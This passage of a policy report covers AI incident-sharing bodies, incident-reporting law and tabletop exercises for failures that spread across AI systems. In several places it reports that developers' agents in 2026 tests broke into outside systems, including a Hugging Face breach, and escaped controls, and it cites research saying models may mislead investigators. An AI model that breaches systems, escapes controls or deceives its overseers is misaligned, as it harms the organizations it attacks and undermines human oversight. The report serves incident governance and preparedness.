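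SAFE would also let government agencies join as "non-controlling observers". This would do no harm if the agencies saw only the finished guidance, but if they sat in on the analysis of a named developer's incident, developers' lawyers would treat a report to SAFE as a report to the government. The final text should specify which agencies can observe and what they can see.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It had apparently not launched by early December.

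Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled their planned AI standards body on FINRA, a private organization that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and fines them, much as NERC does with utilities. The AI body would write rules on pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored its rules.

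The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and FERC oversees NERC, but no government agency would oversee the AI body. The three companies had wanted a government overseer, but their plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to The Information's sources. An overseer would have made the rules harder to ignore, but it would also have given developers more reason to fear the consequences of reporting.

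If the Standards Authority collects incident reports itself, it will have the same problem as NERC, because companies will be admitting failures to the body that judges whether they met its standards. It would then need something like the E-ISAC's code of conduct. The companies could instead have the authority write the reporting standard and send the reports to another body, such as SAFE.

### The candidates side by side

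The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects reports of technical threat indicators no matter which of these bodies receives them, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. The table therefore lists only protections beyond the Act's. "By legal demand" means an enforcer would have to use a subpoena or a similar power.

| Host | Members | What they share | Who pays | Who governs | Extra legal protection | Can enforcers see the reports? |
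|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-ISAC, for comparison | Electricity companies | Cyber and physical threats | The industry, through NERC's assessments | NERC's trustees | None | NERC's compliance staff can't see volunteered reports |
| Government AI-ISAC (planned) | Undecided | AI security threats | Undecided | Undecided, with Homeland Security leading | Undecided | Undecided |
| Private AI-ISAC | Open to industry and government | Threat information of many kinds | Not announced at launch | The association that hosts it | None | Not announced at launch |
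| IT-ISAC | Technology companies | Attackers' methods, including AI | Members | Members | None | By legal demand |
| Frontier Model Forum | A few large developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members | Members | None | By legal demand |
| SAFE (draft) | Developers, deployers, suppliers, researchers | AI incidents and near misses | Undecided | An independent group that no one vendor controls | None | By legal demand, and perhaps as observers |
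| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and any others that join | Perhaps incidents, under its own standard | Undecided | The industry, with no government overseer | None | The authority itself might, and governments by legal demand |
| Fusion center (proposed) | Developers and security agencies | Misuse threats, some classified | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Depends on which agencies join |

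The candidates with the most members have the least settled arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum has been running for three years but covers only a handful of companies. No candidate has a source of money comparable to the assessments that fund NERC, and none of the private ones can promise that enforcers won't obtain a report.

### Reports that the law requires

California, New York and the EU require AI developers to report incidents, but their laws cover fewer events than a sharing center would want. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

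The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

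California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. That fits the wording, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The breach comes closest to the fourth kind, but counting it would have required someone to decide that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI would make that judgment first and would have little reason to lean toward reporting.

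OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the breach. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The AI Office could therefore know what had gone wrong at OpenAI while Anthropic kept running tests with the same weakness.

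GovAI concludes that both systems failed. California's threshold let the breach go unreported, while Europe did not require anyone to act on a report. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would have covered nearly everything that happened that summer. It also calls for developers to preserve the relevant data and for a reliable way to tell whose agent did what.

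It also calls for independent investigations of the more serious cases. Developers now mostly investigate their own models, and a model's account of its own behavior may be unreliable. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that training with rewards can give a model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimize the problem.

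NERC's experience suggests that widening the duty to report won't be enough, since its wider rule brought in only two reports in the first year. To encourage reporting, GovAI proposes testing a safe harbor that would limit penalties for companies that report early and honestly. This is closer to the immunity given to pilots than to NERC's code of conduct, which offers no leniency.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Matias and Zhang, who wrote a memo on the act for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, think it covers too little. Like California's law, it applies to developers based on how much they spend on computing, so it misses what people do with smaller and freely available models.

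Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where its developer can't see what it does. In June researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, and adapt its methods as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the owners of infected machines, such as a clinic or a small company, would probably notice first. A law aimed at OpenAI and Google wouldn't require them to report it, and many wouldn't know whom to call.

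Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone from developers to deployers, under rules that depend on how independently an AI system acts, which tools it has and where people use it. They also want to make reporting cheaper. That goal is the strongest argument for a center like the E-ISAC, whose smallest members pay nothing and can phone at any hour. But a center that took calls from every business using an AI agent would need a good way to filter them, because most would probably concern ordinary software faults.

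NERC's enforcers can't read what a utility volunteers. None of the three jurisdictions separates reporting from enforcement in this way. In New York, a new office called DIGIT will both monitor incidents and enforce the law, according to Matias and Zhang. The EU's AI Office receives reports from companies that it can investigate and that the Commission can fine. In California, the Office of Emergency Services handles the reports and the attorney general enforces the law, but no rule keeps the reports from the attorney general. California does exempt them from public records requests.

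This is reasonable for mandatory reports, since a state that requires companies to report serious incidents needs to read the reports. NERC's separation rule exists mainly for information that companies share voluntarily. Matias and Zhang say the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and a separate center could probably reduce that incentive more for near misses than for disasters.

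### Would developers under investigation talk?

On September 30, 2026, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and can order companies to hand over documents and answer questions in writing. If a developer found that its agents had been getting around a safeguard it advertises to customers, reporting this to a sharing center would help other developers, but it would also create a written record of the failure while the FTC was investigating.

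The FTC wouldn't run any of the candidate centers, but Homeland Security is part of the same federal government, and a developer would have to trust that a report to one agency would not reach another. Utilities' lawyers were still advising caution ten years after NERC adopted its separation policy, even though E-ISAC staff work behind a locked door. Lawyers for a company already under investigation would surely be more cautious. They would probably review every report before the company sent it, which would take away most of its value as an early warning.

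Copying NERC's code would not solve this. NERC could write it because the E-ISAC's staff and the compliance staff both work for NERC. An AI center would not employ the FTC's lawyers, so its code could not bind them. The center could promise not to volunteer reports to the FTC, but the FTC could order the center or the developer to produce them. Only Congress, or the FTC by limiting itself, could offer the kind of assurance that the FAA gives pilots.

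The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act limits how agencies can use threat indicators that companies give the federal government, so a developer might be safer sending an indicator to a government center than to a private one. But the limit covers only the regulation of lawful activities, so it might not stop the FTC from using an indicator to investigate whether the company broke the law. A report about a model that deceived its users may not count as a threat indicator.

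There is also evidence that investigation doesn't stop developers from sharing information. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If so, the inquiry was under way when Anthropic published its account of three break-ins, and when OpenAI let outsiders examine its records and published a technical report. The companies may not have known about it, but both could see that regulators and legislators would take an interest. A company that expects an investigation can gain from coming forward first, and the large developers also have reputations for safety to protect.

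The disclosures, however, mostly concerned events that someone else already knew about or could have discovered. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI admitted its part. AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. So publicity and the threat of investigation can bring out the facts of a known breach, but there is little sign that they bring out the odd behavior in May that nobody outside had seen. A sharing center most needs reports of such unseen behavior, and fear of an enforcer probably discourages those reports most.

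The administration seems to accept part of this argument. CNA reported that at its November 12 meeting, the White House task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. In CNA's account, the legal relief under discussion was for the infrastructure operators, who would often be the victims of an AI attack. Extending it to the developers whose agents carried out the attack would be much harder to defend.

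### What the public would lose

Secret reporting would have had drawbacks for the public in 2026, because several useful responses came only after incidents became public. Anthropic reviewed its tests after reading about OpenAI's. Google confirmed Gemini's incidents only after a press report. If a confidential center had existed, Google could have reported the incidents there and told anyone who asked that it had informed the industry. Legislators would have had less evidence that their laws missed such cases, and customers would have known less about the products they were buying.

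Some secrecy is workable in the electricity industry because NERC's auditors can find a violation without seeing what the utility told the E-ISAC. AI has few written safety standards and hardly any auditors with the right to enter a developer's premises. If a developer's report stays confidential, an enforcer may have no other way to learn the same facts, so a rule keeping reports from enforcers would hide more in AI than it does on the grid.

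The lack of auditors also weakens the developers' case for protection. A utility that reports an open account admits violating a specific rule with a known maximum penalty. Most of what went wrong in the AI tests broke no rule written for AI, although it may have broken ordinary computer-crime or consumer law. Developers have more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers, and a rule aimed at regulators would not protect them from either.

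Confidential reporting doesn't deprive the public of information that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves. A confidential warning in May about the messages OpenAI's agents were leaving would have helped other developers without making the public any worse informed, since OpenAI didn't explain the messages publicly until August. The public loses little if secrecy covers only early, uncertain reports. It loses more when secrecy lasts after the company understands what happened, or when it covers harm to someone outside the company.

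US hospitals work under a law that makes this distinction. Since 2005 they have been able to send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organizations, and courts generally can't make them hand over those analyses. Patients' medical records can still be used in lawsuits. A similar law for AI would protect the report a developer writes for the center, while the FTC, a court or an injured company could still get the logs of what the developer's agents did. Congress would have to pass such a law, and it has struggled even to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

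The center's own rules could provide some of the protection sooner. It could refuse confidentiality to any member that had not told the affected organizations, since two of Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed the break-ins themselves. It could also publish each case, without the technical steps, after a fixed time. SAFE's draft comes close with its 30-day preliminary report, though the "subject to security" condition could become an excuse for not publishing. An outside reviewer not chosen by the developers would have to check what the center held back.

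## Rehearsing a failure that spreads across AI systems

A sharing center can warn a company that the AI model it uses has gone wrong. The company still has to decide whether to switch the model off and how to work without it, and probably few companies have practiced either. These decisions are hardest during an ecosystem-wide AI failure, which spreads across many organizations because they use the same models, tools or suppliers, or because their agents interact.

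### How such a failure spreads

The simplest case is an outage at a model provider. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software across its computing clusters. The software made every machine send heavy requests to its cluster's control system, which overloaded. ChatGPT and the service through which businesses use OpenAI's models were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. Engineers found the cause within minutes, but they needed the overloaded control system to remove the software. Businesses that relied on OpenAI alone lost their AI features at the same time.

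Providers notice most of these problems quickly. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied high-severity incidents in Microsoft's large language model services. Monitoring software detected about 74 percent of them automatically, and about 28 percent needed an urgent software fix. Staff resolved many of the others by rerouting traffic or adding capacity. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), failed deployments made up 35.7 percent of the problems, and some could spread errors to other parts of the same service. A deployer can't reroute a provider's traffic, but it can switch providers if it has prepared to.

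A faulty model update can be harder to notice than an outage because the model may keep answering. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Nothing crashed, so ordinary monitoring would have shown a healthy service. The update had done well in automated tests and with trial users, though some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

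An update also reaches many organizations almost at once. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but customers had to repair many machines by hand, which took some of them days. An AI developer that runs its own model could recover faster by restoring the old version for everyone, but it couldn't undo what its customers' agents had already done.

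Agents that belong to different owners can also set off one another's errors. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two online booksellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook on flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.998 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other's software charged 1.27 times the first seller's price, perhaps because it would have to buy the book before it could ship it. Each round multiplied the prices by about 1.27, and the higher one peaked at $23.7 million. Each program would have passed a test on its own. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes how the collective results of language-model agents can similarly get worse even when no single part malfunctions.

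Language-model agents can also pass mistakes along. An agent may excel at one task and fail without warning at a similar one. A human colleague might question an odd result, but another agent typically accepts it and builds on it, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Agents that run on the same model also tend to miss the same errors, which makes them worse at correcting one another (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

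*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a branching process, a type of model also used for epidemics, to show when one compromised agent can start an outbreak. As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose each agent sends its work to five others, and each of those passes on a given error with probability p. Each agent that passes on the error then leads to an average of R = 5p more agents doing the same. If p is 0.15, R is 0.75 and the chain dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) = 4 agents, including the first. If p is 0.3, R is 1.5 and the tenth step alone adds an average of about 58 agents.

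A check that catches half the errors would bring R down from 1.5 to 0.75. But this assumes the check and the agents make different mistakes. If the same model does the checking, it will probably miss the errors the agents missed.

### What governments and companies have rehearsed

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) drew on two tabletop exercises for its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. Microsoft and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, each hosted one. About 150 AI specialists from government, industry and partner countries took part. The playbook, released on January 14, 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents, which protections apply, and what CISA will do with it.

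Those exercises brought developers and deployers together, which is the right start. But the playbook deals with cybersecurity, so it is a poor fit for failures that involve no attacker, such as a model that starts ordering the wrong goods. A discussion among 150 specialists also doesn't test whether a warning would reach a company with no AI specialist.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", while Anthropic declined to comment (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). AI executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, internet connections, or even power and water. Their planning focuses on educating members of Congress, who would be under pressure to act afterwards. That could improve the laws that follow a disaster, but it wouldn't help a hospital whose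 AI agents had stopped working.

RAND, a research organization, ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, in which former federal officials and others played government policymakers. In the games, China exploited Americans' anger about AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, and that state and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign, without clear lines to federal agencies. It recommends preparing incident playbooks and partnerships with AI developers before a crisis. Because the games assumed an enemy, they did not cover unintended failures.

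Finance may be the first industry to go further. In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on cyberattacks that use frontier AI. The ministries and central banks plan to revise their manuals based on the results and may include private institutions, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*.

### Cyber Storm and Cyber Europe

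Broader cyber exercises are better models for an AI rehearsal because they include customers and suppliers from several industries. CISA's Cyber Storm began in 2006 with about 500 participants and takes place every two years. As in the larger of GridEx's two parts, participants respond to simulated events from their own workplaces.

Cyber Storm IX, an exercise held in April 2024, involved cloud providers and their customers, whose relationship is much like the one between AI developers and deployers. For three days, more than 2,200 people at over 200 organizations responded to simulated attacks that exploited badly configured cloud services, with the food industry as the main victim. Employees of the cloud providers sat in the exercise's control room and answered customers' questions as they would in a real emergency.

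Cloud providers received far fewer requests for help than they expected. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) cautions that some organizations hadn't discovered the attack by the time play ended and that others may not have needed help. But many organizations bought cloud services through resellers and had no direct contact at the provider. Most hadn't examined their service contracts closely, so they didn't know what help to expect or how long restoring an account would take. Some customers were surprised by how little the provider could see of what they ran in its cloud.

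AI deployers would probably make similar mistakes. A company that buys a purchasing agent from a software vendor may not know which developer's model runs it. The developer can see a request for 240 cases of syringes without knowing that the customer needs ten.

The previous exercise, in March 2022, showed how hard it is to see the full extent of a spreading incident. Players learned some of what was happening from simulated social media, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022). National response plans had little influence on what private companies did. Real events kept some senior executives away, so their deputies got to practice making decisions. Seven agencies from five countries drafted a joint warning during the exercise, and a month later four US agencies issued a real one about attackers who could take over industrial control systems. The practice may have helped, though agencies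 that work together daily might have managed without it.

CISA planned Cyber Storm X for the fall of 2026, with about 2,000 participants. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* lists AI risks among the new threats to infrastructure, but it doesn't describe the exercise's scenario.

AI models also have customers in many countries, so Cyber Europe is a useful example of a cross-border drill. In the exercise on June 10 and 11, 2026, about 5,000 people responded to simulated attacks that stopped cross-border trains, disrupted ports and locked up ticketing systems. Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine took part alongside the EU, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). The exercise was the first EU-wide test of a 2025 plan that sets out who does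 what in a cyber crisis.

Players also had to follow the procedure for calling on the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of approved private firms that help with serious incidents (ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026)). Practicing the request is useful because players who don't know how to ask for help will get it late. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said it would evaluate the exercise and set out the lessons in after-action reports, which should show how well the procedure worked.

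### An illustration: the wrong orders

The following hypothetical exercise starts with a faulty update that causes AI agents to react to one another and may end in an outage. Purchasing is a plausible setting because, according to Matias and Zhang, hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations.

Forty companies, including hospitals, supermarkets and manufacturers, play as deployers. Their purchasing agents all use one developer's model. Twenty-eight of the companies receive updates automatically, while 12 have stayed on the old version. The other players are the developer, a rival developer, two resellers, three suppliers with their own sales agents, a sharing center and a government agency.

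The update changes how the model reads catalogs. When a supplier sells by the case, the agent orders one case for each item needed. A hospital that needs 240 syringes, sold in cases of 24, orders 240 cases instead of ten. Orders for items sold singly are still correct, so most orders look normal.

Each company runs a copy of its agent on a simulated ordering system, so no goods move. If a company switches off its agent, the agent's wrong orders actually stop, whereas a simulated attacker in GridEx mostly follows a script. Given what happened in the developers' tests in 2026, planners have to seal off the system and make sure that no fictional supplier shares a name with a real one.

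| Move and time | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1, 08:40 | A warehouse manager asks why a supplier has confirmed 240 cases of syringes. | Does the hospital treat this as a typing error or check its other orders? |
| Move 2, 09:15 | Sales agents respond to the rush by raising prices and quoting longer delivery times. | Do the suppliers' staff overrule agents that are working as designed? |
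| Move 2, 09:30 | A supermarket on the old version finds that its agent has reacted to the delays by ordering a month's stock. | Does the supermarket report a problem when its own agent has no fault? |
| Move 2, 10:05 | A reseller forwards four complaints to the developer as "catalog errors". One of them really is a catalog error. | Who at the developer sees the pattern, and whom do they tell? |
| Move 3, 10:40 | The developer's engineers realize that the update also closed a security hole. | Does the developer restore the old version or take the model offline? |
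| Move 3, 11:00 | The executive who approves withdrawals is on a flight. | Who decides instead? |
| Move 3, 13:30 | Deployers receive an email, apparently from the developer, with a link to a fix. | How do they check that a warning is genuine? |
| Move 4, next day | A supplier has shipped the goods and refuses to take them back. | Which orders stand, and who pays? |

The planners prepare two scenarios for Move 3. If the developer restores the old version, an attacker starts using the security hole. If it takes the model offline, most deployers switch to the rival developer, whose service slows under the load for its own customers too, much as a parallel power line overloads when its neighbor fails.

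Only the developer can withdraw the model for everyone, but each deployer can switch off its own agent and shouldn't need anyone's permission to do so. The exercise would show whether the person on duty knows this and knows how to switch the agent off. At the developer, a deputy should have written authority to withdraw the model when the executive can't be reached. The decision would still be hard, because taking the model offline could hurt customers who use it for more urgent work than buying syringes.

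Warning the deployers could also go wrong for ordinary reasons. The developer may have email addresses only for the people who pay the bills. The resellers know their customers but may not want to tell them a product is faulty before they are sure. The sharing center can reach companies like the supermarket, which don't have the update but are reacting to its effects. The developer should probably send the first warning, with the resellers passing it on and the center warning everyone else. The warning should say which version is affected and how to spot a wrong order, even if the cause is still unknown.

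The simplest fallback for replacing the agents is to repeat last month's order, with a buyer adjusting the essential items by hand. Most companies could probably manage this way for a week. A rival AI provider's model would be quicker if the company had already tested it on its own catalogs, but many companies would be trying it for the first time.

The planners should decide beforehand what counts as success, including response times and whom staff should notify, as Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, reports that specialists advise. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) recommends recording how long decisions took, whether the warning reached someone with authority to act, and who will fix each gap. For the wrong orders, three measures would cover most of this:

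- Time to first warning runs from the first wrong order to the first message that tells another organization the model may be at fault.
- The share of deployers reached is the proportion of the 28 affected companies where someone who can switch off the agent confirms the warning within an hour.
- A fallback works if the company correctly orders its essential items by the end of the day without the faulty model.

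If 21 of the 28 affected companies confirm the warning and 12 of those have a working fallback, the developer could report that it reached 75 percent of its customers, but only 43 percent of the 28 could buy what they needed. The drill can also use the four complaints to test for false alarms, because a developer that took its model offline for every catalog error would soon lose its customers' trust.

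### What utilities have that AI deployers lack

Electricity companies bring trained operators to an exercise, an advantage most AI deployers don't have. The people who run the high-voltage grid must hold a NERC certificate and practice on simulators. A company that uses an AI purchasing agent usually has somebody responsible for the software, but that person may never have bought anything. The buyers who used to do the work may have moved to other jobs, and those who remain will get slower at it.

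Manual fallbacks are only partly available to companies that use AI agents. A utility can send crews to read meters and phone in the results because it still has the equipment and people who know how to use it. A company that adopted agents last year probably still has its old forms and some of its purchasing staff, but one founded this year may never have worked any other way. Banks have long experience with backup plans, yet a study by the financial software company Wolters Kluwer found that 72 percent of them lacked both a kill switch for their AI models and a way to report failures (Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*).

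A reliability coordinator can order utilities across a wide region to cut off customers to save the grid, but nobody coordinates several AI developers. A developer has more power in one respect, since it can change or withdraw a model it hosts for every customer at once. It can't do this to a model that people have downloaded. A government can order a withdrawal, as the US government did when it forced Anthropic to take down two models in June 2026, but it had no agreed procedure for this. A government would also need to know, before ordering one, how many hospitals and payment systems would stop working.

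Regulators have more authority over deployers in some industries. US bank regulators have asked banks what limits they set on AI agents and how they would shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners that makes resilience one of six areas to review. The framework creates no new requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), but a bank that expects questions about shutdown has a good reason to test whether it can shut its agents down.

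Deployers also have no established equivalent of the mutual aid through which utilities lend one another line crews. Mutual aid works because a storm seldom hits every utility at once, so some usually have crews to spare. A faulty model update could hit every customer in the same hour, and the most useful helpers would be companies that use a different model. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve avoids this problem by paying outside firms to be available. An AI version would need people who can, for example, run a hospital's purchasing without its AI agents, and the skills needed vary from company to company.

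### Would people have time to act?

Rehearsing how people would respond may be pointless if AI agents can do the damage before anyone notices. On May 6, 2010, US stock prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In one 14-second period, high-frequency trading programs bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts, largely among themselves, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fall stopped after the exchange's software automatically halted trading in those contracts for five seconds. No committee could have made that decision in time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* warns that language-model trading agents also tend to follow one another, sometimes more strongly than human traders do.

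*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned relying on a person in the loop to approve AI decisions and suggested that keeping somebody accountable overall matters more. A buyer who has to approve 300 orders a day will probably approve some that are wrong.

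The grid faced the same difficulty long before AI. Relays disconnect an overloaded line in a fraction of a second, and operators then spend minutes or hours rearranging power flows and restoring service. AI agents also need something like a relay. A rule that held back any order more than five times the usual size would have stopped the order for 240 cases of syringes so that a person could find out why it was so large.

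A limit has to use the right comparison, though. The two booksellers' prices rose by only about 27 percent each round, so a rule that compared each price with the last one would have allowed every increase, while one that used the previous year's average would have stopped the climb within a few rounds. An exercise is a good way to find this kind of mistake because planners can write an inject that stays just under the limit.

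How much time people have to respond depends on when the harm becomes hard to reverse. If each of the 28 companies places three wrong orders an hour, every hour of delay adds 84 wrong orders, but buyers can cancel them during the hours a supplier needs to pack and ship the goods. A share trade or a bank transfer may be final in seconds. People can therefore still do a lot during a failure in purchasing or customer service, while in trading they can mainly set limits beforehand and clean up afterwards. A rehearsal for traders should spend less time on detection and more on deciding when to switch the agents back on.

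### Live tests or discussion

In a tabletop exercise, a company could claim that its buyers would be able to take over from the agents, but only a test would show whether the buyers' passwords still work. Matthew Rogers, a control-systems expert at CISA, said in September 2026 that nobody can be sure a plan will work until they have tested it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. He urged infrastructure companies to check that they could maintain a minimum level of service without the internet, phones, cloud services or outside suppliers. He also warned that small, isolated tests can give a company false comfort until it tests its whole system. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary in CyberScoop, makes a similar case for realistic exercises in government agencies.

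A live test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A hospital that turns off its purchasing agent might run out of supplies, and Cyber Storm never touches live systems for this sort of reason. But switching off an agent is much easier to reverse than disconnecting a substation, and a company can start with an agent that buys office supplies. Netflix has for years shut down some of its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond, to make its service better able to survive such losses. A deployer could begin by turning off one agent for an hour on an announced day and, if that goes well, try a longer, unannounced test.

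Developers could also send a test warning to every business customer and count how many confirm receiving it, at almost no risk. Actually withdrawing a widely used model as a test would be much more dangerous, because some customers will have built it into services the developer doesn't know about. It would be safer to make the model unavailable for a few minutes to deployers that have volunteered, and a rival developer that expected the extra traffic could learn how much it can absorb.

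Discussion is still better for some questions. Switching off an agent won't show who has to pay for 230 unwanted cases of syringes, or whether a reseller's contract obliges it to pass on a warning. Those questions need lawyers and executives, who are unlikely to spend a whole day watching buyers type orders. Most of the contract problems that came up in Cyber Storm IX would also have come up in a discussion, at much less expense. But the organizations whose main communication channel failed probably needed to try using it to find out.

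It would make sense to hold the tabletop first and the live test a few weeks later. If the tabletop shows that nobody on the night shift is authorized to switch off the purchasing agent, the company can fix that the same afternoon.
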